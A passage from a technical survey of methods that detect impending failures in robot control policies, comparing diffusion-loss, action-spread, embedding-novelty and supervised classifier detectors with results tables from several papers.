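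Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, proposed using the diffusion policy's own training loss instead. DAgger is a training scheme in which an expert corrects the policy during its attempts and the corrections join the training data. In their version, the robot decides when to ask for help, so it needs a signal that it is about to fail. They compute one as follows:

1. The policy generates a chunk A for the current observation O.
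2. The monitor adds random noise ε to A, at a randomly chosen noise level k.
3. The policy's network receives the noisy chunk and the observation, and predicts the noise.
4. The score is the squared error of this prediction, averaged over 512 random draws of noise and noise level.

loss(O, A) = average of ‖ε − ε̂(√α_k A + √(1 − α_k) ε, O, k)‖²

Here ε̂ is the network's prediction, and α_k is close to 1 when there is little noise and close to 0 when there is a lot. The network learned to make this prediction for demonstrated actions, so a high loss suggests that the observation, or the action the policy chose for it, is unlike the demonstrations. Having two good routes, such as left and right around an obstacle, raises the loss only a little, at least at moderate noise levels. If the plan goes left, the noisy version is still closest to the left route, and the network only has to bring it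 back there.

Lee and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated agent that could go around a circle in either direction. Separately trained policies disagreed strongly where the two routes split, even though the demonstrations covered that point. The diffusion loss stayed low there and rose only when the agent was far from both routes.

In this method, the robot asks for help when the loss exceeds a high percentile, usually the 99th, of the losses on the training data for one or two decisions in a row. The method was tested on policies that succeeded about half the time, with 100 simulated episodes per task, and compared with measuring the disagreement among five policies.

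| Task | Diffusion loss: true positive rate | Diffusion loss: true negative rate | Five policies: true positive rate | Five policies: true negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Pushing a T, one expert | 0.83 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Pushing a T, two experts | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.90 |

The two experts in the last row turned the T in opposite directions, so the demonstrations contained two modes. Lee and colleagues suggest that the five policies then disagreed so much on the training data that the threshold became too high to catch most failures. The diffusion loss still caught every failure, but the share of successful runs that triggered no request for help fell from 0.92 to 0.52. The second mode may not be the only cause of this drop, because Lee and colleagues also lowered the threshold from the 99th to the 90th percentile for this task.

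In a fourth task, plugging in a charger, the loss caught 68% of failures with a true negative rate of 0.82. In one run, the robot asked for help as soon as the charger began to slip, 9.1 seconds in, while the five-policy method never reacted and the run timed out at 25 seconds. (The paper's overall figures for the five-policy method on this task can't be right: its accuracy of 0.37 is higher than both its true positive rate and its true negative rate.)

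In Agia and colleagues' tests on the box-closing task, one of the detectors that performed nearly as well as STAC used a version of this loss. It caught every failure and raised no alarm in 94% of successful runs with unfamiliar boxes. A related detector added noise to the action, ran the full denoising process and measured how far the result was from the original. It caught only 37% of failures. This may be because full denoising can turn a heavily noised action into a different but equally good one, which raises the score in successful runs and therefore the alarm threshold.

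### Using the loss with flow matching

Römer and colleagues describe the Diff-DAgger score as not directly applicable to flow matching, since a flow-matching network does not predict noise. The adaptation is small, though. The monitor treats the policy's own chunk A as if it were a demonstration, blends it with noise as in training to get A(τ), and checks the predicted velocity v against its target:

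loss(O, A) = average over τ and ε of ‖v(A(τ), O, τ) − (A − ε)‖²

In general, the method needs whatever target the network learned to predict. It also needs access to the network, because the monitor has to feed it specific noisy chunks, so it can't work through a remote service that returns only finished actions.

Seligmann and colleagues ran ACE, this version of the loss, and their own single-plan check, ACC, on two flow-matching VLAs. The table gives the average area under the precision-recall curve over six tasks on physical robots and over the simulated LIBERO-Plus tasks.

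| Score | X-VLA, physical | π0.5, physical | X-VLA, simulated | π0.5, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, 32 samples | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Flow-matching loss, 32 samples | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| ACC, 1 sample | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.75 |

The loss did slightly better than ACE on physical robots but worse in simulation. ACC had the highest average in every column. ACE raised alarms earlier than ACC in simulation, as expected, because it doesn't require repeated conflicts.

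The results for individual tasks are less reassuring than the averages. With π0.5, ACE ranged from 0.31 on a drawer task to 0.95 on a kitchen task, and the loss ranged from 0.51 to 0.92. ACE should have had an advantage over consistency checks on the cup task, which Seligmann and colleagues included because its demonstrations are multimodal. But with π0.5 it scored 0.41 on that task, while STAC scored 0.61 and ACC 0.60.

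### Token probabilities and sampled actions in VLAs

Uncertainty takes less compute to measure in autoregressive VLAs. They choose each token from a probability distribution, so a single pass shows how strongly the model favoured its choice. Let p_i be the probability of the i-th chosen token and H_i the entropy of the distribution it came from. *SAFE* borrowed four scores from research on language models: the largest and average values of −log p_i and of H_i, taken over all tokens in one decision.

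*SAFE* compared them with scores that sample ten chunks per decision. One is the total variance, the sum of the variances over every action dimension, and three others use only the gripper command, the arm's position or its rotation. Another, called cluster entropy, sorts the ten chunks into groups of similar ones and computes the entropy of the group sizes. Since it groups whole chunks, it keeps the links between steps that ACE drops, but the result depends on how different two chunks must be to count as separate groups. These are the AUROC scores on held-out simulated tasks:

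| Score | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0 reimplementation, SimplerEnv | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest −log p | 0.54 | 0.69 | – | – | 0.62 |
| Average −log p | 0.52 | 0.58 | – | – | 0.55 |
| Largest token entropy | 0.53 | 0.63 | – | – | 0.58 |
| Average token entropy | 0.50 | 0.59 | – | – | 0.54 |
| Total variance | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gripper variance | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
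| Position variance | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Rotation variance | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Cluster entropy | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

Token probabilities were nearly useless for OpenVLA and modestly useful for π0-FAST. The averages cover different sets of policies because π0 has no action tokens to score. On OpenVLA and π0-FAST alone, total variance averages 0.70, still well above the best token score of 0.62.

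A token's probability measures how likely the model was to pick that token, not how likely the robot is to finish the task. OpenVLA's tokens stand for narrow ranges of movement. Token entropy is the same whether the model splits its probability evenly between two neighbouring ranges or between moving left and moving right, although the choice between neighbouring ranges makes no practical difference. A model can also assign a high probability to every token of a wrong action.

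The differences among the four token scores mean little, because the choice of tasks alone can evidently shift their averages by several hundredths. The largest −log p averaged 0.62 on the held-out tasks and 0.56 on the others, even though none of the four scores involves training, so holding out a task should make no difference.

Total variance did surprisingly well for a measure that doesn't distinguish variety from uncertainty. The gripper probably explains this, because total variance and gripper variance are almost equal for every policy in the table. A gripper command is nearly a binary choice between open and closed, so its variance, like entropy, is highest when the samples split evenly and zero when they all agree. Total variance therefore mostly measures uncertainty about whether to grasp or let go, which ACE leaves out.

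## Detecting unfamiliar situations from the policy's own embeddings

Measures of spread miss failures in which the policy is confidently wrong. Novelty detectors can catch these failures because they score the policy's input instead of its output. The score rises as the current input becomes less like those from demonstrations or successful runs. These detectors need no failed runs, and most need no extra action samples.

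### Why embeddings work better than images

Most of a camera image is irrelevant to the task. A new shadow or a person walking past in the background changes thousands of pixels, and a detector that compares pixels can't distinguish such changes from a missing object. The policy's encoder, the first part of its network, compresses the images into an embedding, from which the rest of the network computes actions. In the rope-folding task of Römer and colleagues, the encoder reduces each image from 230,400 numbers to 512.

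Römer and colleagues give two reasons for detecting unfamiliar situations from the policy's embeddings. The encoder is trained together with the policy, so it tends to keep details that help to choose an action and filter out the rest. Because the encoder has already learned to extract these details, a detector can also learn from a small number of runs. One of their detectors performed significantly worse when it was given raw images instead.

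A policy's embedding may miss changes that its encoder hasn't learned to represent. If no demonstration shows a glass in the robot's path, for example, training gives the encoder little pressure to represent one, and a glass might barely change the embedding. Results from Agia and colleagues' box-closing task give some evidence of such gaps. With familiar box sizes, a distance measured in the policy's own embedding caught only 25% of failures. The same distance measured in embeddings from CLIP and ResNet, two general-purpose image networks, caught all of them and raised no alarm in 95% of successful runs. The inputs may explain part of the difference, because the policy's encoder received three-dimensional point clouds while CLIP and ResNet received ordinary images. The alarms from CLIP and ResNet also came late, on average 16 to 18 seconds into a 24-second task.

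### Measuring distance from familiar embeddings

PCA-kmeans summarises the familiar embeddings as a set of clusters. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, took it from an earlier detector that also needed failed runs, and kept only the part that does not. It works like this:

1. The encoder turns every observation in the demonstrations into an embedding z.
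2. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which these embeddings vary most. The detector keeps only the coordinates along those directions, P(z).
3. K-means clustering sorts the shortened embeddings into 64 groups and computes the centre c_j of each group.
4. At run time, the detector shortens the new embedding in the same way and measures the distance to the nearest centre.

score = min_j ‖P(z) − c_j‖

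Having many centres suits a task with separate stages, because embeddings from reaching, grasping and lifting may lie far apart. But Euclidean distance treats all directions alike, although familiar embeddings may vary widely in one direction and hardly at all in another. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. If the familiar embeddings have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, its square is

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

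When the coordinates are uncorrelated, this formula divides each squared deviation by the variance of that coordinate and adds the results. In an invented two-dimensional example, the familiar embeddings centre on (0, 0), with a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.04 along the second.

| New embedding | Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3² / 4 = 2.25 |
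| (0, 1) | 1 | 1² / 0.04 = 25 |

The point (3, 0) is farther from the centre than (0, 1), but it is only 1.5 standard deviations away, which is quite ordinary, while (0, 1) is five standard deviations away. If PCA kept only the first axis, (0, 1) would land exactly on the centre, and PCA-kmeans would miss it.

The Mahalanobis distance has the opposite weakness, because it summarises all the familiar embeddings with one mean and covariance, as if they formed a single cluster. Suppose half of them lie near −10 on some axis and half near +10. Their mean is 0, so a new embedding at 0 scores 0 even though no familiar embedding is near it. Its distance to the nearest cluster centre would be 10.

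Agia and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance for their box-closing results, with successful runs as the reference. They also tried distances to the 1, 5 or 10 nearest familiar embeddings, but found the Mahalanobis distance the most stable.

### The last-layer Mahalanobis distance

Seligmann and colleagues adapted this distance to VLAs and called the result last-layer Mahalanobis distance (LLMD). It uses the activations that the network's final layer turns into actions. These activations consist of one vector, or token, for each of the H actions in the chunk. The vectors combine information from the images, the instruction and the robot state.

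In a flow-matching policy, the activations also vary randomly from one sample to the next, even when the scene stays the same, because the network receives a noisy action sequence along with the observation. LLMD removes this variation by drawing one noise sample, ε*, and reusing it for every observation, always at τ = 0, the start of the denoising process. In training, the network receives pure noise at that point whatever the scene, so ε* is a normal input in every situation. Later in the process, the partly denoised actions depend on the scene, so any fixed sequence would be an unusual input in some scenes.

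The full procedure has four steps:

1. After fine-tuning, the detector runs the network once on each observation in the fine-tuning data, with ε* as the noise.
2. For each token position i, it computes the mean μ_i and covariance Σ_i of the activations.
3. At run time, it computes the activations f_i(O) for the current observation, again with ε*.
4. It computes the squared Mahalanobis distance at every position and takes the largest.

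LLMD = max_i (f_i(O) − μ_i)ᵀ (Σ_i + λI)⁻¹ (f_i(O) − μ_i)

The small constant λ prevents division by a variance close to zero. In the two-dimensional example, λ = 0.01 would raise the smaller variance from 0.04 to 0.05 and lower the score of (0, 1) from 25 to 20. Because LLMD takes the maximum, a single unusual token can trigger an alarm.

Using a separate mean and covariance for each position, instead of one for all positions, greatly improved detection. The average area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.74 to 0.91 across six physical tasks with X-VLA, and from 0.63 to 0.75 across five tasks with π0.5. The π0.5 average excludes the cup task, where the figures in the paper's ablation contradict its main results. Seligmann and colleagues suggest that the network relies on different features for actions further in the future, which are harder to predict.

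The result can depend on which fixed noise sample ε* is used. For π0.5 on a kitchen task, the 95% confidence interval of the area under the curve ran from 0.41 to 0.82 over three random seeds. A team could test several noise samples beforehand, but without failed runs it couldn't directly tell which one detects failures best.

On the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus, LLMD averaged 0.87 for X-VLA and 0.64 for π0.5, compared with 0.96 and 0.75 for ACC. LLMD tended to do better than ACC on loops and default motions, but like ACC, it can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction. LLMD also requires the fine-tuning data, which a team using someone else's model may not have.

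### Testing a network on unfamiliar input

Neural networks are usually most accurate on inputs similar to their training data. Random network distillation (RND) turns this limitation into a novelty score. The method comes from reinforcement learning, where it encourages an agent to explore states it has not visited. Römer and colleagues apply it to observation embeddings and call their version RND-OE:

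1. They create a target network g with random weights and never train it.
2. They train a second network f, the predictor, to reproduce the output of g on embeddings from successful runs.
3. At run time, both networks receive the current embedding z, and the score is the distance between their outputs.

score = ‖f(z) − g(z)‖

The target g is an arbitrary function, so the predictor learns to match it only on or near its training examples. The target has four layers and the predictor six, so that the predictor has enough capacity to fit the target closely on familiar data. Training used 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each physical one. The error may still be small on some unfamiliar embeddings, because the predictor may happen to match the target there too.

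Xu and colleagues proposed a different learned score, logpZO, which uses flow matching to turn an observation into noise, whereas a flow-matching policy turns noise into actions. Here, O is the observation vector of image embeddings and robot state, and Z is a noise sample of the same length.

1. For any s between 0 and 1, training forms the blend O(s) = (1 − s)O + sZ and teaches a network v to predict Z − O from O(s) and s.
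2. At run time, the detector takes a single step from the new observation towards the noise: Ẑ = O + v(O, 0).
3. The score is the squared length ‖Ẑ‖².

Familiar observations should turn into typical noise. The probability density of a noise vector Z is proportional to exp(−‖Z‖²/2), so a long vector is improbable. Xu and colleagues also tested a score that estimates the density of the observation itself. This requires estimating how much the flow stretches or compresses space along its whole path, which is hard when the vectors have hundreds of dimensions.

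Taking a single step changes what the logpZO score measures. Standard flow matching pairs each observation O with noise Z drawn independently of it. At s = 0 the network receives only O, so its best prediction is the average of Z − O over all possible noise samples. The noise has zero mean, so this average is −O, which gives Ẑ = 0. With a well-trained network, Ẑ should therefore be near zero for familiar observations, not a typical noise sample. The score can still rise on unfamiliar observations, because the network was not trained to predict −O for them. This makes logpZO more like RND than a true density estimate, since both measure a network's error on a task it learned only from familiar data. Following the flow in many small steps would come closer to the original idea.

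Seligmann and colleagues compared RND, logpZO and LLMD on the same last-layer activations. On six physical tasks, the area under the precision-recall curve averaged 0.92, 0.90 and 0.91 respectively for X-VLA, and 0.73, 0.76 and 0.72 for π0.5. For these policies at least, a simple distance (LLMD) on well-chosen activations works about as well as a second network (RND or logpZO). The choice of activations mattered far more than the choice of method. RND's average for π0.5 fell from 0.73 to 0.49 when it received activations computed with random noise at all stages of denoising, instead of the fixed sample at τ = 0.

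### Comparing novelty scores in simulation

Xu and colleagues built logpZO as part of a framework called FAIL-Detect, in which they tested nine scores on four simulated tasks:

- In Square, the robot places a square nut on a rod.
- In Transport, two arms move a hammer from a closed container to a bin.
- In Can, the robot moves a drink can from one bin to another.
- In Toolhang, it assembles a frame from several parts.

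They created unfamiliar conditions by moving one camera up 10 cm during the run, as if someone had bumped it. They ran the flow-matching policy 1,000 times per task under familiar conditions and 2,000 times with the camera bump. The bump lowered its success rate from 98% to 84% on Can, from 85% to 63% on Transport and from 77% to 53% on Toolhang. The thresholds came from 747 to 989 successful runs per task without the bump, many more than most teams would collect on a physical robot.

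Six of the scores were learned, meaning they came from a network trained for the purpose. The other three (PCA-kmeans, STAC and a measure of how smooth the planned motion is) were post-hoc, meaning the detector computed them directly from the policy's embeddings or actions. The version of RND in this test received the action chunk as well as the observation. Four tasks, two conditions and two measures of accuracy gave 16 comparisons.

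| Score | Type | Among the best three | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | learned | 11 of 16 | 9 or 10 of 16 (the paper gives both) |
| RND | learned | 10 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| STAC | post-hoc | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| PCA-kmeans | post-hoc | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Taking the best score in each setting gives an average balanced accuracy of about 76%. No single detector achieved this average because the best score varied by setting, and a user would not know in advance which one to choose.

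The lead of logpZO also depends on how the comparison counts errors. Half of the 16 comparisons use balanced accuracy. The other half use a weighted accuracy,

β × true positive rate + (1 − β) × true negative rate,

where β is the share of runs that succeed. On Can under familiar conditions, β is 0.98, so catching failures counts for nearly everything and false alarms for almost nothing. A detector that raised an alarm on every run would score 0.98 on this measure and 0.5 on balanced accuracy. According to Xu and colleagues, logpZO stood out on weighted accuracy in particular, while RND kept a better balance between the two kinds of error.

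STAC was at a disadvantage because it used a constant threshold, as in its original design, while the other scores used thresholds that changed over the run. When Xu and colleagues gave STAC a changing threshold too, its weighted accuracy doubled from 0.38 to 0.76 on Square without the bump, but fell from 0.72 to 0.46 on Transport with the bump. The learned scores are clearly faster. Computing logpZO took about 0.04 seconds per decision, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC with 256 sampled chunks.

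In several failed runs, logpZO rose just as something visibly went wrong. It jumped when the nut slipped out of the gripper in Square and when the arms dropped the hammer in Transport. In these cases the detector reacts to the unfamiliar state the mistake produced, so the alarm comes after the mistake.

The score may not have jumped in response to the images. Xu and colleagues found that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple robot state, such as whether the gripper was open or closed, than on visual features. Gripper state and visual features often change together, since a gripper that drops its nut can close further than one still holding it. A detector that relies on the gripper reading would catch a dropped nut but could miss one released normally in slightly the wrong place.

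### Unfamiliar does not mean failing

The main weakness of novelty scores is that they can flag unfamiliar situations that the policy handles successfully. In the box-closing task, all three embedding distances flagged every successful run with an unfamiliar box. In failed runs, the policy's own embedding raised its first alarm after an average of 1.6 seconds, compared with 8.2 seconds for CLIP and 15.5 for ResNet. Such an early alarm probably reflects the size of the box more than any mistake by the robot. Agia and colleagues gave their policies point clouds specifically to make changes in size and position more noticeable, which may have made the policy's encoder unusually sensitive to them.

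Römer and colleagues found many false alarms on other tasks too. The table gives true positive rates (TPR) and true negative rates (TNR).

| Task | PCA-kmeans TPR | PCA-kmeans TNR | logpZO TPR | logpZO TNR | RND-OE TPR | RND-OE TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| Stacking blocks | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Push-T | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
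| Folding a rope (physical) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Pushing a chair (physical) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Average | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

PCA-kmeans raised false alarms in about three quarters of successful runs. On the chair task, every test run started with the chair in an unfamiliar pose, and PCA-kmeans flagged every run at the first decision. RND-OE raised false alarms in more than half of successful runs. logpZO raised far fewer false alarms but missed 45% of failures. Its balanced accuracy was 0.69, compared with 0.67 for RND-OE and 0.61 for PCA-kmeans.

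The thresholds explain some of this. As in the comparison of ACE with STAC, each method had its own type of threshold, and PCA-kmeans had the most sensitive type. Römer and colleagues also used the same successful runs to train RND-OE and set its threshold. The predictor's errors are likely to be lower on those runs than on new ones, so the threshold may be too low. They suspect that using separate runs for training and for setting the threshold would reduce false alarms. Agia and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each calibration run only with the other runs, but that did not prevent the false alarms on unfamiliar boxes.

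On Push-T, an embedding distance did well in tests by Agia and colleagues, but none of the three scores in the table had a balanced accuracy above 0.58 on rollouts from the same dataset. One difference is that Agia and colleagues added up the score over the whole run. A running total grows with time, and failed runs often last longer than successful ones. Römer and colleagues found that running totals worked much better on tasks where failed and successful runs differed greatly in length, so run length, as well as novelty, may have contributed to the earlier result.

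### Reducing false alarms on harmless novelty

A better embedding would help little when a situation is unfamiliar but harmless. Römer and colleagues tested whether detectors respond to novelty or failure by comparing scores from successful runs in unfamiliar conditions with scores from failed runs in familiar ones. A novelty detector tends to score the successful runs higher, while a failure detector should score the failed runs higher. On average, RND-OE gave the failed runs clearly higher scores, and the gap was wider than for PCA-kmeans or logpZO. But the two groups' scores could still overlap widely, and the true negative rate of 0.45 suggests that many successful runs had at least one high score.

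Last-layer activations don't solve the problem, even though only one layer separates them from the actions. Seligmann and colleagues point out that these activations also contain information from earlier layers that the final layer learns to discard. Two sets of activations can therefore differ a lot and still lead to the same action.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to require that the novelty lasts. Römer and colleagues argue that policies can often get through a brief unfamiliar stretch, while a longer one lets errors build up. They therefore sum the novelty score over a sliding window of recent decisions, as they do for ACE. With the most sensitive type of threshold, this greatly reduced false alarms compared with using only the latest score, and delayed detection only slightly. But when RND-OE worked alone with a constant threshold, the best window was a single decision, so no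 summing. Persistence also can't separate harmless from harmful novelty when the change lasts for the whole run, as with an unusually large box, so summing the score from start to finish did not help the embedding distances.

Xu and colleagues question whether all of these alarms are false. In their tests on physical robots, thresholds set from familiar runs sometimes flagged nearly every success in unfamiliar conditions, but many of those successes were slow or jerky. They suggest that such runs should perhaps count as failures. An operator who cares about the quality of the motion might agree, but one who only needs the towel folded would still consider the stops unnecessary.

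The policy's actions help show whether it is coping with an unfamiliar scene, which a novelty score alone does not measure. The policy may be coping if its sampled chunks form a clear plan, but probably isn't if they are scattered. Römer and colleagues' full detector, FIPER, therefore raises an alarm only when RND-OE and the action entropy ACE are both high. Its true negative rate averaged 0.65, compared with 0.45 for RND-OE alone and 0.56 for ACE alone. Its true positive rate was 0.92, slightly above RND-OE's, which is possible only because the combined detector used different windows and a more sensitive type of threshold.

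FIPER raises an alarm only when both RND-OE and action entropy are high, so it can miss a policy that is confidently wrong in an unfamiliar scene, because that policy's action entropy is low. Seligmann and colleagues instead raise an alarm when either LLMD or ACC is high, which can catch such a failure but also produces the false alarms of both detectors.

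## Training a detector on failed runs

A novelty detector learns only from demonstrations or successful runs, so it can't learn which unfamiliar situations are harmless. A team that also has labelled failures can train a classifier to distinguish success from failure directly. However, the team has to collect failed runs, and the classifier may miss kinds of failure that those runs didn't include. Failures are easy to collect in simulation, where OpenVLA fails nearly half of its attempts at LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks. It is harder to know whether a classifier will recognise failures on tasks it has never seen.

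### How SAFE works

*SAFE* proposes a small classifier that reads a VLA's internal activations:

1. Researchers run the policy on several tasks and label each rollout as a success or a failure. They don't mark when a failure began.
2. At each decision, the detector takes the activations of the policy's last layer, just before the network turns them into token probabilities (OpenVLA and π0-FAST) or a velocity (π0).
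3. The policy produces many activation vectors per decision, so the detector reduces them to one vector e_t, for example by averaging them.
4. A small network turns e_t into a failure score.

There are two versions. SAFE-MLP uses a multilayer perceptron g, a simple network without memory. A sigmoid function σ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1, and the detector adds up the results:

s_t = σ(g(e_1)) + … + σ(g(e_t)).

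SAFE-LSTM uses an LSTM, a network that carries information from one decision to the next, and directly outputs a score between 0 and 1.

Using one label per rollout mislabels many steps. If the robot reaches for a pot normally and drops it later, the reach is labeled a failure. Training can still work because successful rollouts contain similar reaches labeled as successes. SAFE-LSTM uses a cross-entropy loss, which is minimized by a score of 0.5 for an activation pattern that is equally common in failed and successful runs. A pattern that appears only in failed runs can score close to 1.

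SAFE-MLP's loss makes the mislabelling worse because it gives the most weight to the earliest steps, when a failing run is most likely to look normal. The loss adds up s_t over all steps of a successful rollout and t − s_t over all steps of a failed one. Since s_t is itself a running sum of the outputs at each step, a three-step rollout counts the first step's output three times, the second's twice and the third's once.

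The design relies on failures from different tasks producing similar activations in the policy. When *SAFE* plotted the activations of π0-FAST in two dimensions, failed runs from different tasks ended up in the same region, and one run entered it after the robot dropped a pot. But the robot also behaved similarly in most of these failures, with unstable actions and the arm moving out of the camera's view. Failed runs of OpenVLA, which tends to freeze or shake in various positions, formed many small clusters instead.

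### Results on unseen tasks

For each test on LIBERO-10, *SAFE* set aside three tasks at random and trained on 60% of the rollouts from the other seven, 210 in all. Since π0 succeeds 85% of the time, only about 30 of its training rollouts were failures. In SimplerEnv, another simulator, *SAFE* set aside one of four tasks for each of two robots. The table gives AUROC scores on unseen tasks and, for comparison, the average on seen tasks. Because failed runs last longer, each LIBERO rollout counts only up to the length of the shortest one for its task.

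| Detector | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0 reimplementation, SimplerEnv | Average, unseen | Average, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.780 | 0.814 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.770 | 0.823 |
| Nearest neighbours, cosine distance | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.739 | 0.813 |
| STAC-Single | – | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.737 | 0.742 |
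| logpZO | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.710 | 0.797 |

The nearest-neighbour and logpZO detectors also use failed runs here. The nearest-neighbour score is

score = d(e_t, successes) − d(e_t, failures),

where d is the average distance to the most similar stored activations. For logpZO, *SAFE* trained one model on successes and another on failures, and subtracted their scores. SAFE-MLP's lead over these two detectors therefore shows the value of training a classifier on the failures, not the value of having failures at all. STAC-Single is the only detector in the table that needs none. On the three combinations where it applies, SAFE-MLP averages 0.795, or 0.06 more.

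Much of SAFE-MLP's lead comes from SimplerEnv. On the three LIBERO combinations alone, it averages 0.757 and the nearest-neighbour detector 0.748.

*SAFE* argues that novelty detection is too strict for a generalist policy, which will often meet tasks absent from its training data and may still do them well. Seligmann and colleagues object that a supervised detector needs to be trained on failures representative of the ones it will face. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* that activations recorded after a mistake describe only failures the detector has already seen. Both sides can be right, since *SAFE* is concerned with new tasks and the objections are about new kinds of failure.

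### Finding the moment of failure

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, keep the single label per rollout but don't apply it to every step. They train an LSTM with two losses. The first compares a failed rollout with a successful one:

loss 1 = max(0, m − highest score in the failed rollout + highest score in the successful rollout)

The failed rollout needs only one suspicious moment, as long as it scores higher than anything in the successful rollout by the margin m. The second loss treats the step with the sharpest rise in the score as the start of the failure, and requires scores to be higher from then on:

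loss 2 = max(0, m′ − average score from the rise onwards + average score before it)

In a hypothetical example, a failed rollout has the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7, and the highest score in a successful rollout is 0.3. With m = 1, the first loss is 1 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5, so training continues to raise the 0.8 and lower the 0.3. The failed rollout's scores rise most sharply at the third step, averaging 0.15 before it and 0.75 from there on. This difference of 0.6 exceeds m′ = 0.5, so the second loss is already zero.

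On unseen tasks, this detector had the highest balanced accuracy in all three simulated tests. VLABench is another set of simulated tasks.

| Policy and benchmark | Hide-and-Seek | SAFE-MLP | Nearest neighbours, cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.834 | 0.775 | 0.639 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.892 | 0.801 | 0.623 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 0.713 | 0.641 | 0.704 |

The first loss accounts for most of the detector's performance. Averaged over seen and unseen tasks, the detector for OpenVLA scored 0.825 with the first loss alone, 0.579 with the second alone, and 0.843 with both. The sharpest rise is of little use until the detector has learned from the first loss which moments are suspicious.

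Park and colleagues attribute their lead to avoiding mislabelled steps. When they gave every step the label of its rollout and changed nothing else, balanced accuracy fell by about 19 percentage points, to roughly 0.65 for OpenVLA. However, SAFE-MLP also labels every step this way and averages 0.80 on the same tasks, so mislabelling can't explain the whole drop.

A more direct solution is for people to mark the failing steps, but this takes a lot of work. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) reduces that work by first training the detector on rough labels computed from the policy's actions. People then label only the rollouts on which the detector is least certain. The rough label is a weighted sum that grows with the disagreement between consecutive action chunks and with the size of the actions. It should therefore miss a frozen robot, one of the failures it is meant to catch, because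 the robot's actions are small and consistent. The human labels would have to correct this.

### Using actions instead of activations

*ActProbe* needs only the action chunks and the written instruction, so operators can use it without access to the policy's activations. At each decision, it computes the disagreement between overlapping chunks and the magnitude of the new chunk (the square root of the sum of its squared action values). Oversized corrections, which often come before a failure, raise the magnitude. An LSTM receives both numbers and the share of the time limit that has passed. Its memory starts from an embedding of the instruction. Training uses one label per rollout.

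*ActProbe* trained detectors on 50 rollouts per task and compared them on the first quarter of each rollout. On unseen tasks, the paper's own detector had an average AUROC of 0.738 over four combinations of policy and benchmark, compared with 0.648 for SAFE-MLP. On seen tasks, the averages were almost equal, at 0.773 and 0.762. This fits the paper's explanation that activations mix the policy's behaviour with the appearance of the scene, so a detector that uses them can overfit to the training scenes.

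Despite its emphasis on actions, ActProbe also depends heavily on the instruction. In a test with GR00T, a VLA from NVIDIA, on five categories of simulated household tasks, ActProbe averaged 0.77 with the correct instruction, 0.67 with none, and 0.57 with an instruction from a different category. SAFE-MLP averaged 0.66.

Training on failure labels also gave only a small gain over the best detector that doesn't use them. With π0.5 on unseen household tasks, ActProbe scored 0.721 and a reproduction of FIPER, which combines novelty with action entropy, scored 0.710. But ActProbe needs only one sampled action chunk per decision, while FIPER needs many.

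### Coping with changed scenes and instructions

A trained detector can also do badly on a familiar task if the scene or the wording changes. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) prepare SAFE for such changes by adding altered runs to its training and calibration sets. In simulation, they place distracting objects in the scene or reword the instruction without changing its meaning. They then run the policy again, because it may now fail where it succeeded before.

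For OpenVLA in altered simulated scenes, adding altered runs to both the training data and the calibration set raised the area under the curve from 0.594 to 0.801. Adding them only to the training data gave 0.651, and only to the calibration set gave 0.678. Unlike an ordinary AUROC, this measure depends on the calibration set. Rajaprakash and colleagues drew each curve from only nine threshold settings, and a detector that always raises an alarm scores 0 instead of 0.5. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose only from 0.859 to 0.873, and always predicting failure would score 0.831. The simulated tests changed the conditions but, unlike SAFE's tests, did not hold out whole tasks.

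Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026), in *VLA-Scope*, first identify what has changed and then predict whether the policy will cope. Their system uses three logistic regressions, each of which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability:

1. The first decides from the initial image and the instruction whether the situation is unfamiliar.
2. If it is, the second picks one of seven kinds of change, such as a moved camera, different lighting or a reworded instruction.
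3. The third predicts failure from the kind of change, 14 statistics of the actions so far and a running average of the policy's activations, compressed to 32 numbers.

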